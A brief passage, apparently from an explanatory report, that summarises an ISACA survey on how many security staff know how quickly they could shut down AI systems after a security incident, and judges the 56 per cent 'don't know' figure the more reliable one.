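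ISACA, a professional certification body, ran the largest of these surveys, with more than 3,400 respondents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* reports that 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could shut down AI systems after a security incident, while 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour. The 56 per cent figure is probably more reliable, because people can accurately report that they don't know, while those who estimated under an hour may never have timed a shutdown.
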